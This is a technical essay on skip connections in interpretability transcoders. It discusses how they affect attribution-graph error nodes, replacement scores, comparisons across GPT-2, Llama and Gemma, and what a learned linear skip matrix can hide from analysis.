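Suppose the transcoder in the source's layer leaves an error of $(0.5, 0)$. Without a skip in the middle layer, this error has a direct edge of 0.5 to A and none to B. The skip turns the error into $(0.25, 0.3)$, so the edge to A shrinks and B gains an edge of 0.3.

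This is not necessarily a fault, because the real MLP layer also receives the missing $(0.5, 0)$. If the layer responds to it as the skip does, the edge correctly traces part of B's activation to something unexplained. An active relay latent would also pass the error on.

The two designs behave differently when the error has no effect on the real layer's output, because a skip cannot filter out weak inputs. If there is no other input, a relay latent with a threshold of 1 correctly stays off. The skip still writes $(-0.25, 0.3)$, so the middle layer needs an error node of $(0.25, -0.3)$ to cancel it. B then has an edge of 0.3 from the earlier error and one of −0.3 from the later error. The edges correctly sum to zero, but the graph contains two sizeable effects from errors where the plain transcoder's graph has none.

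Lindsey and colleagues suspect that skips pass on errors from earlier layers and amplify their effect on later computation. They think this may explain why lower reconstruction error did not lead to better replacement scores in their experiments. The algebra shows that skips can pass on and amplify errors, but whether they amplify them depends on the matrices. In the example, the skip reduces the length of the error vector from 0.5 to about 0.39.

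Lindsey and colleagues also point out that reconstruction error and attribution graphs treat the skip differently. In reconstruction error, everything the skip outputs counts toward the transcoder's accuracy. An attribution graph traces that output back to its inputs, and the part that comes from earlier errors remains unexplained. A skip can therefore reproduce its own layer accurately even when much of what it passes on is unexplained.

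### How tracing software treats the skip

Tracing software has to keep each MLP layer's true output while letting the gradient through the skip alone. One way to do this is to replace the output $y$ with

$$\tilde{y} = W_{\text{skip}}Nr + \text{stop}\big(y - W_{\text{skip}}Nr\big)$$

where "stop" leaves a value unchanged but blocks its gradient, and $N$ is frozen. The two skip terms cancel, so the value is still $y$, but its derivative with respect to the stream is $W_{\text{skip}}N$. The backward pass then multiplies by $I + W_{\text{skip}}N$ at each layer, and nobody has to list the $2^n$ terms.

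To compute the error nodes, the program must subtract the skip's contribution from the true output, along with the latents' contribution and the constant. Otherwise, the skip's contribution ends up in the error. The library circuit-tracer had this bug until version 0.3.1, released in January 2026. According to the release notes from Decode Research, which maintains the library, the bug inflated the error nodes and their outgoing edges in graphs made with skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3.

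In the two-dimensional example, suppose the middle layer's true output is $(-0.9, 1.2)$, the skip gives $(-1, 1.2)$, and no latent is active there. The correct error is $(0.1, 0)$. Leaving the skip out of the calculation makes the error $(-0.9, 1.2)$, so the error node has an edge of 1.2 to B when it should have none. If the edge from the source latent also passes through the skip, it contributes another 1.2, and B's incoming edges add up to twice its real pre-activation.

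Such a bug makes skip transcoders look worse than they are, because the graph attributes to error what the skip computed correctly. Anyone comparing older graphs for these models should therefore check which version produced them.

The software represents what the skip carries only in the weights of the graph's edges, not as a separate node. The package documentation, PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists latents, error nodes, input tokens and output logits as the nodes. Its table of supported models distinguishes single-layer from cross-layer transcoders but does not mark which ones have a skip. The library has supported Gemma Scope 2 transcoders since version 0.3.0, and the word "affine" in a folder name identifies the ones with a skip.

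Version 0.5.0, released in April 2026, added support for TopK latents, which EleutherAI uses in its skip transcoders. Users have to specify TopK and $k$ in a configuration file.

EleutherAI has released its own tracing library, Attribute. Hanna and colleagues cite it as another open implementation of Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm, and Lindsey and colleagues say it supports CLTs. Neither group explains how Attribute handles skip connections.

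### Weights that do not depend on the prompt

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. Plain transcoders also give researchers weights that nearly hold for every prompt, because the dot products between latents are fixed. With RMSNorm, the frozen normalisation is $N = \Gamma/\rho$, where $\Gamma$ is a fixed diagonal matrix and $\rho$ is the size of the vector at that token. For two latents at the same position, the direct path has the weight

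$$w_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{\rho^{t}}\; e_j^{\top}\Gamma^{t} d_i$$

Only the factor $1/\rho^{t}$ changes with the prompt, and it rescales all the weights into latent $j$ equally. Their signs and relative sizes stay the same.

This is no longer true with a skip, because each layer in between has its own $\rho$, which affects the skip path but not the residual path. In the example, if the middle layer's normalisation divides by $\rho$, the weights from the source latent, per unit of activation, are $1 - 0.5/\rho$ to A and $0.6/\rho$ to B.

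| $\rho$ in the middle layer | Weight to A | Weight to B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 2.4 |

The same latent excites A on one token and inhibits it on another, even though no matrix has changed. How often this sign change happens in a real model depends on how much $\rho$ varies between tokens and how strong the skip is compared with the residual path.

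Each term of the expansion, such as a path through two particular skips, still has a fixed weight computed from the matrices, which is then divided by the values of $\rho$ at the layers the path passes through. Researchers could therefore report the terms with no skip or one skip separately, which for $n$ layers means $n + 1$ numbers for each pair of latents. They could also use typical values of $\rho$ and accept a weight that is only right on average. Paths through attention similarly multiply fixed matrices by attention weights that depend on the prompt.

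Prompt-independent weights are hard to interpret even without a skip. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of them reflect interference, where directions overlap although the latents have no meaningful connection. They still used prompt-independent weights to explain how a model adds small numbers. A dense skip matrix gives almost every pair of latents at least one more overlap, because it maps each decoder direction to a new vector that later encoders may partly match. Many of these weights never appear in an attribution graph because the two latents are not active on the same prompt. A table of weights for all prompts includes them, so a researcher would need to check which latents are active together before treating a large weight as part of a circuit.

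## Do skip connections make attribution graphs better?

Two groups have compared attribution graphs made with and without skip connections, and they disagree about whether skips help. Lindsey and colleagues found that skips usually left less of a model's answer traceable to the prompt, and they don't consider skip transcoders a clear improvement. McDougall and colleagues found that skips reduced the number of latents needed to account for an answer. Google DeepMind calls the skips in Gemma Scope 2 "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for circuit analysis.

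The two groups overlap. Callum McDougall and Neel Nanda co-wrote both publications, and Gonçalo Paulo and Stepan Shabalin helped invent the skip transcoder and also helped write the section that reports the unfavourable result. The groups differ most in what they measured.

### What the replacement score measures

An attribution graph full of readable latents still explains little if most of their input comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore introduced the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

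To calculate it, they take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these normalised edges, the strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total influence of each node on every other is the sum over all paths:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the sum of the entries of $B$ from token embeddings to the output. If the graph includes several possible output tokens, the sum weights each output token's entries by that token's probability.

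The replacement score equals the probability that a random walk backwards from the output stops at a token rather than an error node. At each step, the walk follows an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's normalised weight. It stops when it reaches a token or an error node, because these have no incoming edges.

Long chains therefore get low scores, because the walk can end at an error at any step. If errors supply 10% of each node's input, a five-step chain scores $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Ameisen and colleagues also use a completeness score, which averages the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, giving more weight to influential nodes. The same chain has a completeness score of 0.9.

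On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found similar completeness scores for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and single-layer transcoders, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37 respectively. Path length could account for most of this gap. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the single-layer transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the replacement scores.

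By this reasoning, a skip should raise the replacement score because it removes relay latents, which shortens the paths and gives the walk fewer chances to end at an error. If the score falls anyway, another effect must outweigh this advantage.

Replacement scores from different publications are hard to compare, because they depend on the prompts, the number of active latents and the amount of pruning. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a library for training CLTs, reports scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a median of 0.66 with a different set of public latents for Llama 3.2 1B. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the same name for a different quantity on the website Neuronpedia, the share of influence that flows through latents the user has grouped together.

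### How a lower error can come with a lower score

Reconstruction error credits the skip's whole output, while the replacement score credits only what traces back to tokens. Leaving constants aside, the residual stream $r$ is the sum of a part that comes from tokens and latents and a part that comes from earlier errors, so the skip's output also has two parts:

$$W_{\text{skip}}N\,r = W_{\text{skip}}N\,r_{\text{known}} + W_{\text{skip}}N\,r_{\text{error}}$$

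Both parts can reduce the squared error. Only the part from $r_{\text{known}}$ can raise the replacement score.

Suppose a later latent receives 10 units of input from an MLP layer. With a plain transcoder, the layer's latents supply 7 units and its error node 3. If 70% of the influence on those latents traces back to tokens, then $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ of the 10 units traces back to tokens.

With a skip transcoder, the latents supply 4 units, the skip supplies 5, and the error node supplies only 1. Let $q$ be the share of the skip's contribution that traces back to tokens. The traceable share of the 10 units is now

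$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.5\,q$$

If $q$ is 0.7, as it is for the latents, the traceable share rises to 63%. It drops below 49% only if $q$ is less than 0.42. Latents receive errors too, so the traceable share drops that low only if the skip carries a much larger proportion of errors than they do.

It might, for a plausible reason. Each latent reads one direction, which training selected because it was useful, whereas the skip matrix reads every direction of the stream, including those that earlier transcoders reproduced badly.

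The absolute values in the score can also count against a skip. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, a skip passed on an error that the real layer would have filtered out, which gave latent B an edge of 0.3 from one error node and −0.3 from another. Suppose B also has an edge of 1.2 from a latent in the middle layer. The two errors cancel, but their absolute values make up 0.6 of the total of 1.8, so a third of the walks that reach B end at an error. None of those walks would end at an error with a plain transcoder whose relay latent stayed off.

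### Results on GPT-2 and Llama

Lindsey and colleagues trained each design on GPT-2 small for 100 million tokens. The single-layer transcoders had 131,072 latents per layer, and the CLTs had 32,768. Each CLT latent has several decoders, so the total parameter counts were roughly equal. A skip adds only about 0.3% more parameters to transcoders this wide, so extra capacity can't account for much of its effect.

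They calculated replacement scores on 260 curated prompts, without pruning the graphs. GPT-2 produces unusually large vectors at the first position of any text, which distorts the scores. They therefore began each prompt with an extra end-of-text token and left it out of the attribution.

Skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain ones at the same L0, but their replacement scores were generally worse, except when very few latents were active. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did best overall, although plain single-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

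On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders had higher replacement scores than plain transcoders at the same L0, but lower scores than CLTs.

The relation between error and score was similar on both language models. Within each design, a lower reconstruction error went with a higher replacement score, roughly along a line:

$$\text{score} \approx a - b \times \text{error}$$

Adding a skip lowers the error, which raises the score, but it also lowers the intercept $a$. At equal reconstruction error, a skip transcoder therefore scored worse on both language models. At equal L0, the reduction in error outweighed the lower intercept on Llama but usually did not on GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues show these results as curves and don't state how large the differences are.

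The exception for very sparse transcoders fits the rank argument, since a plain transcoder with few active latents is least able to approximate a linear map. This advantage may have limited practical use. Lindsey and colleagues estimate from experiments with ReLU CLTs that researchers should train with about five to ten times as many active latents as they want in the final graph, and then prune. Someone who wants 10 latents per token would train with 50 to 100, which is further from the extreme sparsity at which the skip helped.

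A skip also improved one of the other designs. To save memory, Lindsey and colleagues tried an "incremental CLT", in which each layer has a single decoder that latents from all earlier layers share:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\sum_{\ell' \le \ell} f^{\ell'}$$

The tenth latent of every earlier layer, for example, writes in the same direction at layer $\ell$. This design performed about as well as plain transcoders with the same number of parameters, but adding a skip made it perform about as well as a full CLT. Lindsey and colleagues had no explanation yet, but the result shows that skips don't always make graphs worse.

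### Do inherited errors explain the lower scores?

Lindsey and colleagues describe no test of their explanation that skips pass on and amplify errors from earlier layers.

The success of CLTs offers some indirect support. In a list of open questions, Nanda and Lindsey consider whether MLP layers are partly linear and a CLT's cross-layer connections capture the linear part. They then ask why skip transcoders, which should also capture it, do worse in attribution graphs. Inherited errors would explain the difference, because a skip passes on everything in the residual stream and a CLT latent does not.

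Researchers could test this explanation on existing transcoders by comparing the length of each error vector before and after it passes through the later skips, which would show whether the skips amplify errors. They could also measure how much of the error nodes' influence on the output travels through skips. If most of that influence went through attention and the residual stream instead, the lower scores would need another explanation.

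Short training is one alternative explanation. This study used 100 million tokens, whereas Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained the original skip transcoders on 8 billion. At the batch size Paulo and Belrose used, 100 million tokens would last fewer than 800 steps, and Whipp needed around 50,000 steps to fit a linear map to one GPT-2 layer by gradient descent. The skips lowered the reconstruction error even so, but longer training might change the replacement scores.

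A software error is also possible. Until January 2026, circuit-tracer wrongly left the skip's contribution in the error nodes, which would lower the scores of skip transcoders in any study that used it. Lindsey and colleagues correctly describe how to count the skip in the score, so their calculation may well have been sound. Repeating the comparison with current software would show whether the error affected the result.

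### Fewer latents in Gemma 3

McDougall and colleagues built attribution graphs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", which the model has to complete with the rest of the acronym. To measure how concentrated the influence was, they ranked the latents by their influence on the answer and counted how many it took to reach a given fraction of the total. CLTs needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders, and adding a skip connection reduced the number for both.

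Graphs with fewer important latents are easier to read, so this is an advantage. However, the count can fall even when less of the answer traces back to the prompt. Suppose four latents each supply a quarter of the answer's input, and each gets all its input from a separate relay latent. The random walk visits each of the eight latents with probability 0.25, so their total influence is 2, and it takes seven of them to reach 80% of that total. If tokens supply 80% of the relay latents' input and errors supply the rest, the replacement score is 0.8.

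Now suppose a skip connection replaces the relay latents. Four latents remain, with a total influence of 1, and all four are needed to reach 80% of that total. If the skip connection increases the error, so that tokens supply only 60% of each latent's input, the replacement score falls to 0.6.

| Measure | With relay latents | With a skip |
|---|---|---|
| Latents needed for 80% of the latents' influence | 7 | 4 |
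| Replacement score | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The graph with the skip connection is better on one measure and worse on the other. Part of the improvement is because the skip connection has no node, so the count leaves out its effect.

### Why the two groups may disagree

The comparisons differ in several other ways as well:

| | Lindsey and colleagues | McDougall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
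| Latents | ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK | JumpReLU, with a penalty on very frequent latents |
| Prompts | 260 for GPT-2 | One shown |
| Measure | Share of influence that traces back to tokens | Number of latents needed for a given share of influence |
| Effect of the skip | Usually worse on GPT-2, better on Llama | Better |

The choice of measure could explain the whole disagreement, since both findings can be true of the same graph. The number of prompts also matters, because one prompt can show that a skip sometimes helps but not how often.

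The penalty on latents that activate very often is a more likely cause than the activation function. The penalty may put plain transcoders at a disadvantage, whereas ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK performed similarly in Lindsey and colleagues' experiments.

The effect of the skip may also depend on the language model. The skip did better on Llama and Gemma, which have gated MLP layers, than on GPT-2, whose MLP layers are not gated. GPT-2 may also be a poor test case, because at least one of its layers has a linear part that is close to rank 1 and needs no dense skip. But three models are too few to separate these possible causes, and the models also differ in size and training data.

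Sparsity could also reconcile the results. Some of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders have a target L0 of only 10. If McDougall and colleagues used these for their graphs, their result would agree with the exception Lindsey and colleagues found for very sparse transcoders.

It is therefore too strong to call skip connections "strictly beneficial". McDougall and colleagues show that a skip connection improves reconstruction and, on one prompt, reduces the number of influential latents. They do not report replacement scores, which the other study found that skip connections make worse.

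### Better predictions without a better score

A higher replacement score does not necessarily mean that the transcoders reproduce the language model's behaviour better. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders for GPT-2 on two losses at once: the reconstruction error of every layer, and the KL divergence between the original model and a version in which the transcoders replaced all the MLP layers, with no errors added back.

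| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Average FVU | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The transcoders became much better at reproducing the model's predictions, but slightly less of the influence in their graphs traced back to tokens. This can happen because the two measures apply to different models. The KL divergence is computed for a model that runs on the transcoders alone. An attribution graph adds the transcoders' errors back, so its activations match the original model's however poor the transcoders are. The graph's score measures how much of the influence traces back to tokens rather than to those errors.

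Lindsey and colleagues suggest that more weight on reconstruction, or a different end-to-end loss, might have worked better. They don't report comparable figures for a plain transcoder, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skip contributed to the drop in score.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar result with pruned neurons, where adding a trained linear map as a skip lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence. Giving each active neuron a further correction of its own had the same effect, so skips are not the only change that can improve reconstruction without improving predictions.

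Their attribution graphs support the same conclusion. On 30 short prompts, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons when between 10 and 100 units were active per token. Pruned neurons with the trained map had a lower KL divergence, but this depended on the map, so the comparison is not exact. TopK transcoders did not beat the neurons even on the replacement score.

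Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, like FVU, and use KL divergence to judge how well a replacement model works as a whole. Their median replacement scores also fell as the language models grew, from 0.62 on Gemma 3 1B to 0.49 on Gemma 3 27B. If skip connections do spread errors, they would spread more of them in larger models.

A high score also does not guarantee that a graph shows the steps the model takes. CLTs have the best replacement scores, but Shabalin and Piotrowski have preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections in CLTs do not match the model's own computation. In two public CLTs, the less a latent resembled any single neuron, the more it wrote to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

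Ameisen and colleagues warn against treating such scores as goals in themselves. They check their graphs by changing a latent's activation and comparing the effect in the original model with the effect the transcoders predict. For their CLTs, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the differences grew over further layers. Neither group reports tests of this kind with and without a skip.

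### Do the latents respond as the layer does?

A more local version of this test compares Jacobians. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder and the real MLP layer. The latents that closely match a single neuron gave about the same similarity by themselves, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05.

The result does not show whether a skip helps. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculate a transcoder's Jacobian from its active latents alone, with no $W_{\text{skip}}$ term, and they do not say whether they used the Gemma Scope 2 versions with a skip or those without. They label only two transcoders as having skips, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B, and they included neither in this test. If the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had no skips, the figure of 0.3 is correct for them but is not evidence about skips.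 If they did have skips, 0.3 describes only the latents, because the calculation left the skip out.

The experiment does give the rank argument some empirical support. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the highest cosine similarity that any matrix of rank $k$, the limit for a plain transcoder with $k$ active latents, could reach:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

where $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of the MLP layer's Jacobian. In late layers, pruned neurons were 0.1 to 0.2 points closer to the MLP's Jacobian than the transcoders were, and they came most of the way to this ceiling. A plain transcoder therefore cannot do much better than the pruned neurons, however well it is trained. A skip transcoder can in principle exceed the ceiling, because its skip matrix can have full rank.

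Plain transcoders would show low agreement for the other latents if those latents were copying a linear map one direction at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead take the low agreement as a sign that these latents do not reflect the layer's real computation. To see why copying would lower agreement, suppose that $k$ latents reproduce a matrix exactly on $k$ perpendicular input directions and ignore the rest. If the matrix acts equally strongly in all $d$ directions, the cosine similarity between the latents' Jacobian and the matrix is $\sqrt{k/d}$. Gemma 3 4B has $d = 2560$, so 25 such latents would reach only about 0.1.

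Copying a linear map could also explain why these latents differ so much between training runs. Many sets of directions would copy the map equally well, so each run could learn a different one. In TopK transcoders, the encoder directions of latents that match no neuron stayed fairly close to their random starting values (median cosine similarity 0.48), while those of neuron-like latents moved far away.

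If this explanation is right, a skip should take over the copying, and latents that match no neuron should become rarer or more consistent between runs. The rough comparison of two Llama transcoders, one with a skip, showed neither change, but the two also differed in language model and sparsity level. The matched pairs in Gemma Scope 2 would allow a proper test.

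## What does the linear term hide from analysis?

Someone who studies a layer through a transcoder usually works from a list of its latents, each with an explanation and example passages. The skip matrix isn't on that list, although it acts on every token. Training doesn't penalize it, and nobody has labelled its parts.

A short argument shows how much the list can leave out. Take an MLP layer and any matrix $B$, and change the layer so that it computes $\text{MLP}(x) + Bx$. Adding $B$ to the skip matrix of the old layer's transcoder gives a transcoder for the new layer, with exactly the same error:

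$$\big(\text{MLP}(x) + Bx\big) - \big(W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + (W_{\text{skip}} + B)\,x + b\big) = \text{MLP}(x) - \big(W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b\big)$$

The two transcoders have the same latents, explanations, L0 and interpretability scores. Someone who reads only the latents can't tell the two layers apart, even if $B$ deletes a concept from the residual stream. A plain transcoder would either need different latents for the new layer or make larger errors.

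### What the matrix could contain

Supporters of the skip mostly expect it to hold copies and rotations of concepts that earlier layers already wrote. There is some evidence of such repetition. When McDougall and colleagues assembled multi-layer models from sparse models of single layers, they kept selecting latents from different layers for roughly the same concept, and had to filter them out by comparing early decoder directions with later encoder directions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* also predicts that single-layer transcoders will rediscover a feature at each layer. However, Paulo and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs on neighbouring MLP layers learn disjoint sets of features. Some of the repetition may therefore come from features that persist in the residual stream without any MLP layer copying them.

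Lindsey and colleagues observe that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. There is evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix, but attribution graphs for addition show separate latents for particular combinations of inputs. A skip matrix can keep the helix intact, because an invertible linear map only rotates or stretches it, but then no latent shows that the helix passed through.

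The matrix could also erase things. Suppose an earlier latent writes a direction $v$ of length 1, and the skip matrix of a later layer contains the term $-vv^{\top}$. Ignoring normalisation, the stream after that layer is

$$r - v\,(v \cdot r)$$

and nothing of $v$ is left in it. The earlier latent's edges to everything after that layer then cancel, and the graph has no relay latent to show why. Lindsey and colleagues already list suppressive effects among the open problems of attribution graphs, and erasure inside a skip is an especially hard case.

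The linear term may also hide computation that runs on a large share of tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues found a broad, unspecific latent while studying how GPT-2 small completes a range of years. They ranked the latents in layer 10 by variance and kept only the top $k$, for every $k$ up to 100. The transcoder did better than the same number of neurons until they added the 24th latent, when its performance dropped sharply. That latent raised the scores of all the tokens about equally. They could identify it because it was a separate unit in the ranking. If a skip matrix had produced the same effect, the ranking would have had no entry for it.

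Some training recipes make this more likely because they penalise latents that activate often but not the skip path. McDougall and colleagues used a strong penalty of this kind to eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens from their residual-stream SAEs.

The most misleading content would be a linear stand-in for a nonlinear function. Suppose a layer writes an output only when two features are both present, and each is present on half of all tokens, independently of the other. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the features are present and 0 otherwise, the layer computes $ab$. The best affine approximation is

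$$ab \approx 0.5a + 0.5b - 0.25$$

which explains two thirds of the variance. It also gives 0.25 when only one feature is present, where the real output is 0. A single latent could compute $ab$ exactly, but it would be active on a quarter of all tokens. If sparsity is expensive enough, training will prefer the affine version, and an attribution graph will then show $a$ contributing on tokens where $b$ is absent and $a$ has no effect in the real layer.

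### The same layer can be divided in several ways

The one-neuron ReLU examples showed that a skip weight can take different values without changing the output. The same freedom exists for every ReLU latent in a transcoder. For a latent with encoder direction $e$, bias $\beta$ and decoder direction $d$,

$$d\,\text{ReLU}(e \cdot x + \beta) = d e^{\top}x + \beta d + d\,\text{ReLU}(-e \cdot x - \beta)$$

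Flipping the latent in this way adds $de^{\top}$ to the skip matrix and leaves the transcoder's output unchanged. A transcoder with $m$ latents therefore has $2^m$ versions with identical outputs and different skip matrices. These versions all have the same squared error, but their sparsity penalties can differ, because a latent that was active on a fraction $p$ of tokens is active on $1 - p$ of them after the flip. TopK and JumpReLU latents do not have this exact symmetry, but what ends up in the skip matrix still depends on how strongly training restricts the use of latents.

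A small model makes the dependence visible. Suppose a feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens. When it is present, the input's projection onto its direction is 1. When it is absent, interference from other features makes the projection vary around zero with variance $\sigma^2$. The layer filters this out and writes an output of 1 or 0. A latent with a threshold can reproduce the layer almost exactly, at a cost of $\lambda p$ if each active latent costs $\lambda$. An affine skip avoids the penalty but makes a squared error of

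$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\sigma^2}{p + \sigma^2}$$

The skip is cheaper when $\lambda$ is greater than this error divided by $p$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the results are:

| Share of tokens with the feature | Best skip slope | Penalty above which the skip is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.91 |

With a penalty of 0.2, the most common feature goes into the skip and the other two get latents. With a penalty of 0.6 for the same layer, the feature present on 1% of tokens also moves into the skip, where only half its strength gets through. TopK has no penalty, but it keeps only the $k$ largest latents, which should have a similar effect.

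The skip matrix also depends on the training objective. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their sparse models on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence, which gives less weight than squared error alone to output that doesn't affect predictions. If a skip transcoder had used its skip mainly to reproduce such output, fine-tuning could change the matrix a lot.

Claims about what a layer's skip matrix does should therefore specify which transcoder the matrix comes from. Researchers could use Gemma Scope 2 to measure how much this matrix changes with the transcoder's sparsity. Neither McDougall and colleagues nor Paulo and colleagues report this comparison.

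### Does exact attribution amount to understanding?

Because the skip path is linear, any effect that travels through it has an exact size and source, and the edges into a latent still add up to its pre-activation. In this sense the skip hides nothing, which is an advantage over an error node, where tracing has to stop.

Exact attribution is not enough for understanding, however. If a set of transcoders had no latents, only skip matrices and error nodes, every edge in the graph would still be linear, the edges would still add up exactly, and everything would trace back to a token or an error. But the graph would explain hardly anything, because it would contain no intermediate steps. Exact attribution gives the size and source of an effect. To understand the effect, a person also has to know what the computation in between does and on which other inputs it would do the same.

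Attribution is also exact only for the linearised model of one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare that model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point but can diverge from the function further away. In the example with $ab$, the graph shows an effect of 0.5 for $a$ whether or not $b$ is present, which is exact for the transcoder but wrong for the layer.

The residual stream is also a dense linear path, but analysts' acceptance of it doesn't justify accepting the skip path. The residual path is an identity matrix with no learned weights. It carries what an earlier latent wrote unchanged, so there is nothing in it to interpret.

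Attention heads are a better precedent. They move vectors through learned matrices, and attribution graphs include those paths in their edges without explaining the matrices. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". In their graph, edges through attention heads connect latents for a word such as "Digital" to latents for saying its first letter. A reader can understand such an edge from the latents at its two ends. A learned linear map on a path therefore need not make a graph uninterpretable, and this may also hold for a skip.

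The comparison with attention heads has limits. A head's matrix can have only as many independent directions as the head has dimensions (64 out of 768 in Pythia 160M), and its attention pattern shows which tokens it reads from. A skip matrix can use all 768 directions and acts on every token. Ameisen and colleagues also list the missing account of attention as a limitation of their method, so the precedent mostly shows that analysts tolerate this gap, not that they understand what it leaves out.

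The last reply is that latents become cleaner when they no longer have to do linear work. On Pythia 160M with 32 active latents, the skip raised the fuzzing score by only one point and the detection score by 2.2. With 64, Paulo and colleagues found larger gains, from 83.7 to 86.9 on fuzzing and from 77.5 to 81.1 on detection. Sampling error probably doesn't explain these larger gains, but the plain transcoder with 64 latents had an unexpectedly high loss, so some of the gain may reflect a bad training run. The scores also don't cover the skip, so cleaner latents explain the layer better only if what moved into the skip is simple or unimportant.

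### Splitting the matrix into directions

To find out what moved there, researchers have to read the matrix itself. The standard tool for this is the singular value decomposition, which writes the skip matrix as a sum of separate channels:

$$W_{\text{skip}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Channel $i$ reads the input direction $v_i$ and writes the output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. If $u_i$ is close to $v_i$, the channel amplifies what is already in the stream along $v_i$. If $u_i$ is close to $-v_i$, the channel erases that information. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are perpendicular, the channel copies the information to a new direction. To label a channel, an analyst could list the earlier latents that write along $v_i$ and the later latents that read along $u_i$.

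The singular values alone are a poor guide to which channels matter, because they don't reflect how much the input varies. A channel with a strength of 1 and an input variance of 0.25 contributes 0.25 to the variance of the skip's output, while a channel with a strength of 0.1 and an input variance of 100 contributes 1. Analysts can correct for this by decomposing $W_{\text{skip}}\,C^{1/2}$, where $C$ is the covariance of the inputs. The square of each singular value is then that channel's contribution to the output variance.

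The channels have at most $d$ input directions, all perpendicular to each other. Features in superposition overlap and can far outnumber $d$, so a single channel will usually mix several features.

The decomposition is also least informative when the skip is a pure rotation, the case that supporters of the skip consider most likely. A rotation has equal singular values in every direction, so any set of perpendicular input directions can serve as the singular vectors. Weighting by the covariance picks out one set, but those directions are the principal components of the input, which are the same for every rotation.

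If trained skips resemble the best affine maps that Whipp fitted, some layers would have a single important channel to read and others several hundred. Nobody appears to have published the singular value decomposition that Paulo and colleagues suggested in January 2025.

The decomposition could also help expose linear stand-ins. For each important channel, an analyst can compute the real layer's response to a small change along $v_i$, which is $J(x)\,v_i$, on many tokens. If the layer is linear in that direction, the response is the same on every token. In the example with $ab$, the real response to $a$ is 1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the other half, while the skip's response is always 0.5.

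### Reading the skip between pairs of latents

Singular vectors have no labels of their own, but latents do. A second approach therefore asks how strongly the skip connects an earlier latent $s$ to a later latent $t$. With one skip in between and normalisation left out, the weight is

$$w^{\text{skip}}_{s \to t} = e_t \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_s$$

where $d_s$ is the decoder direction of the first latent and $e_t$ the encoder direction of the second. A large positive weight from a latent for Texas to a latent for saying "Austin", for example, would suggest that the skip carries part of a factual association.

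The weights far outnumber the entries in the skip matrix. Two layers with 131,072 latents each have about 17 billion pairs, but in Gemma 2 2B all of these weights come from a skip matrix with 5.3 million entries, so most of them can't be independent. If the skip were a rotation and the directions were random, the weights would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02. Each earlier latent would then have around 350 weights more than three standard deviations from zero by chance.

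Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study this problem in small networks that must pass many features through a few dimensions. They find that, alongside the weights a network needs, there are interference weights, which don't improve the network's performance and may worsen it. In a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so an analyst could not separate them by keeping only the largest.

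Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, confirmed this in a trained one-layer transformer. They fitted a transcoder to its MLP layer and calculated all of the roughly 331 million weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. The token "IN" had its largest direct output weight to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Useful and harmful weights occurred at every size.

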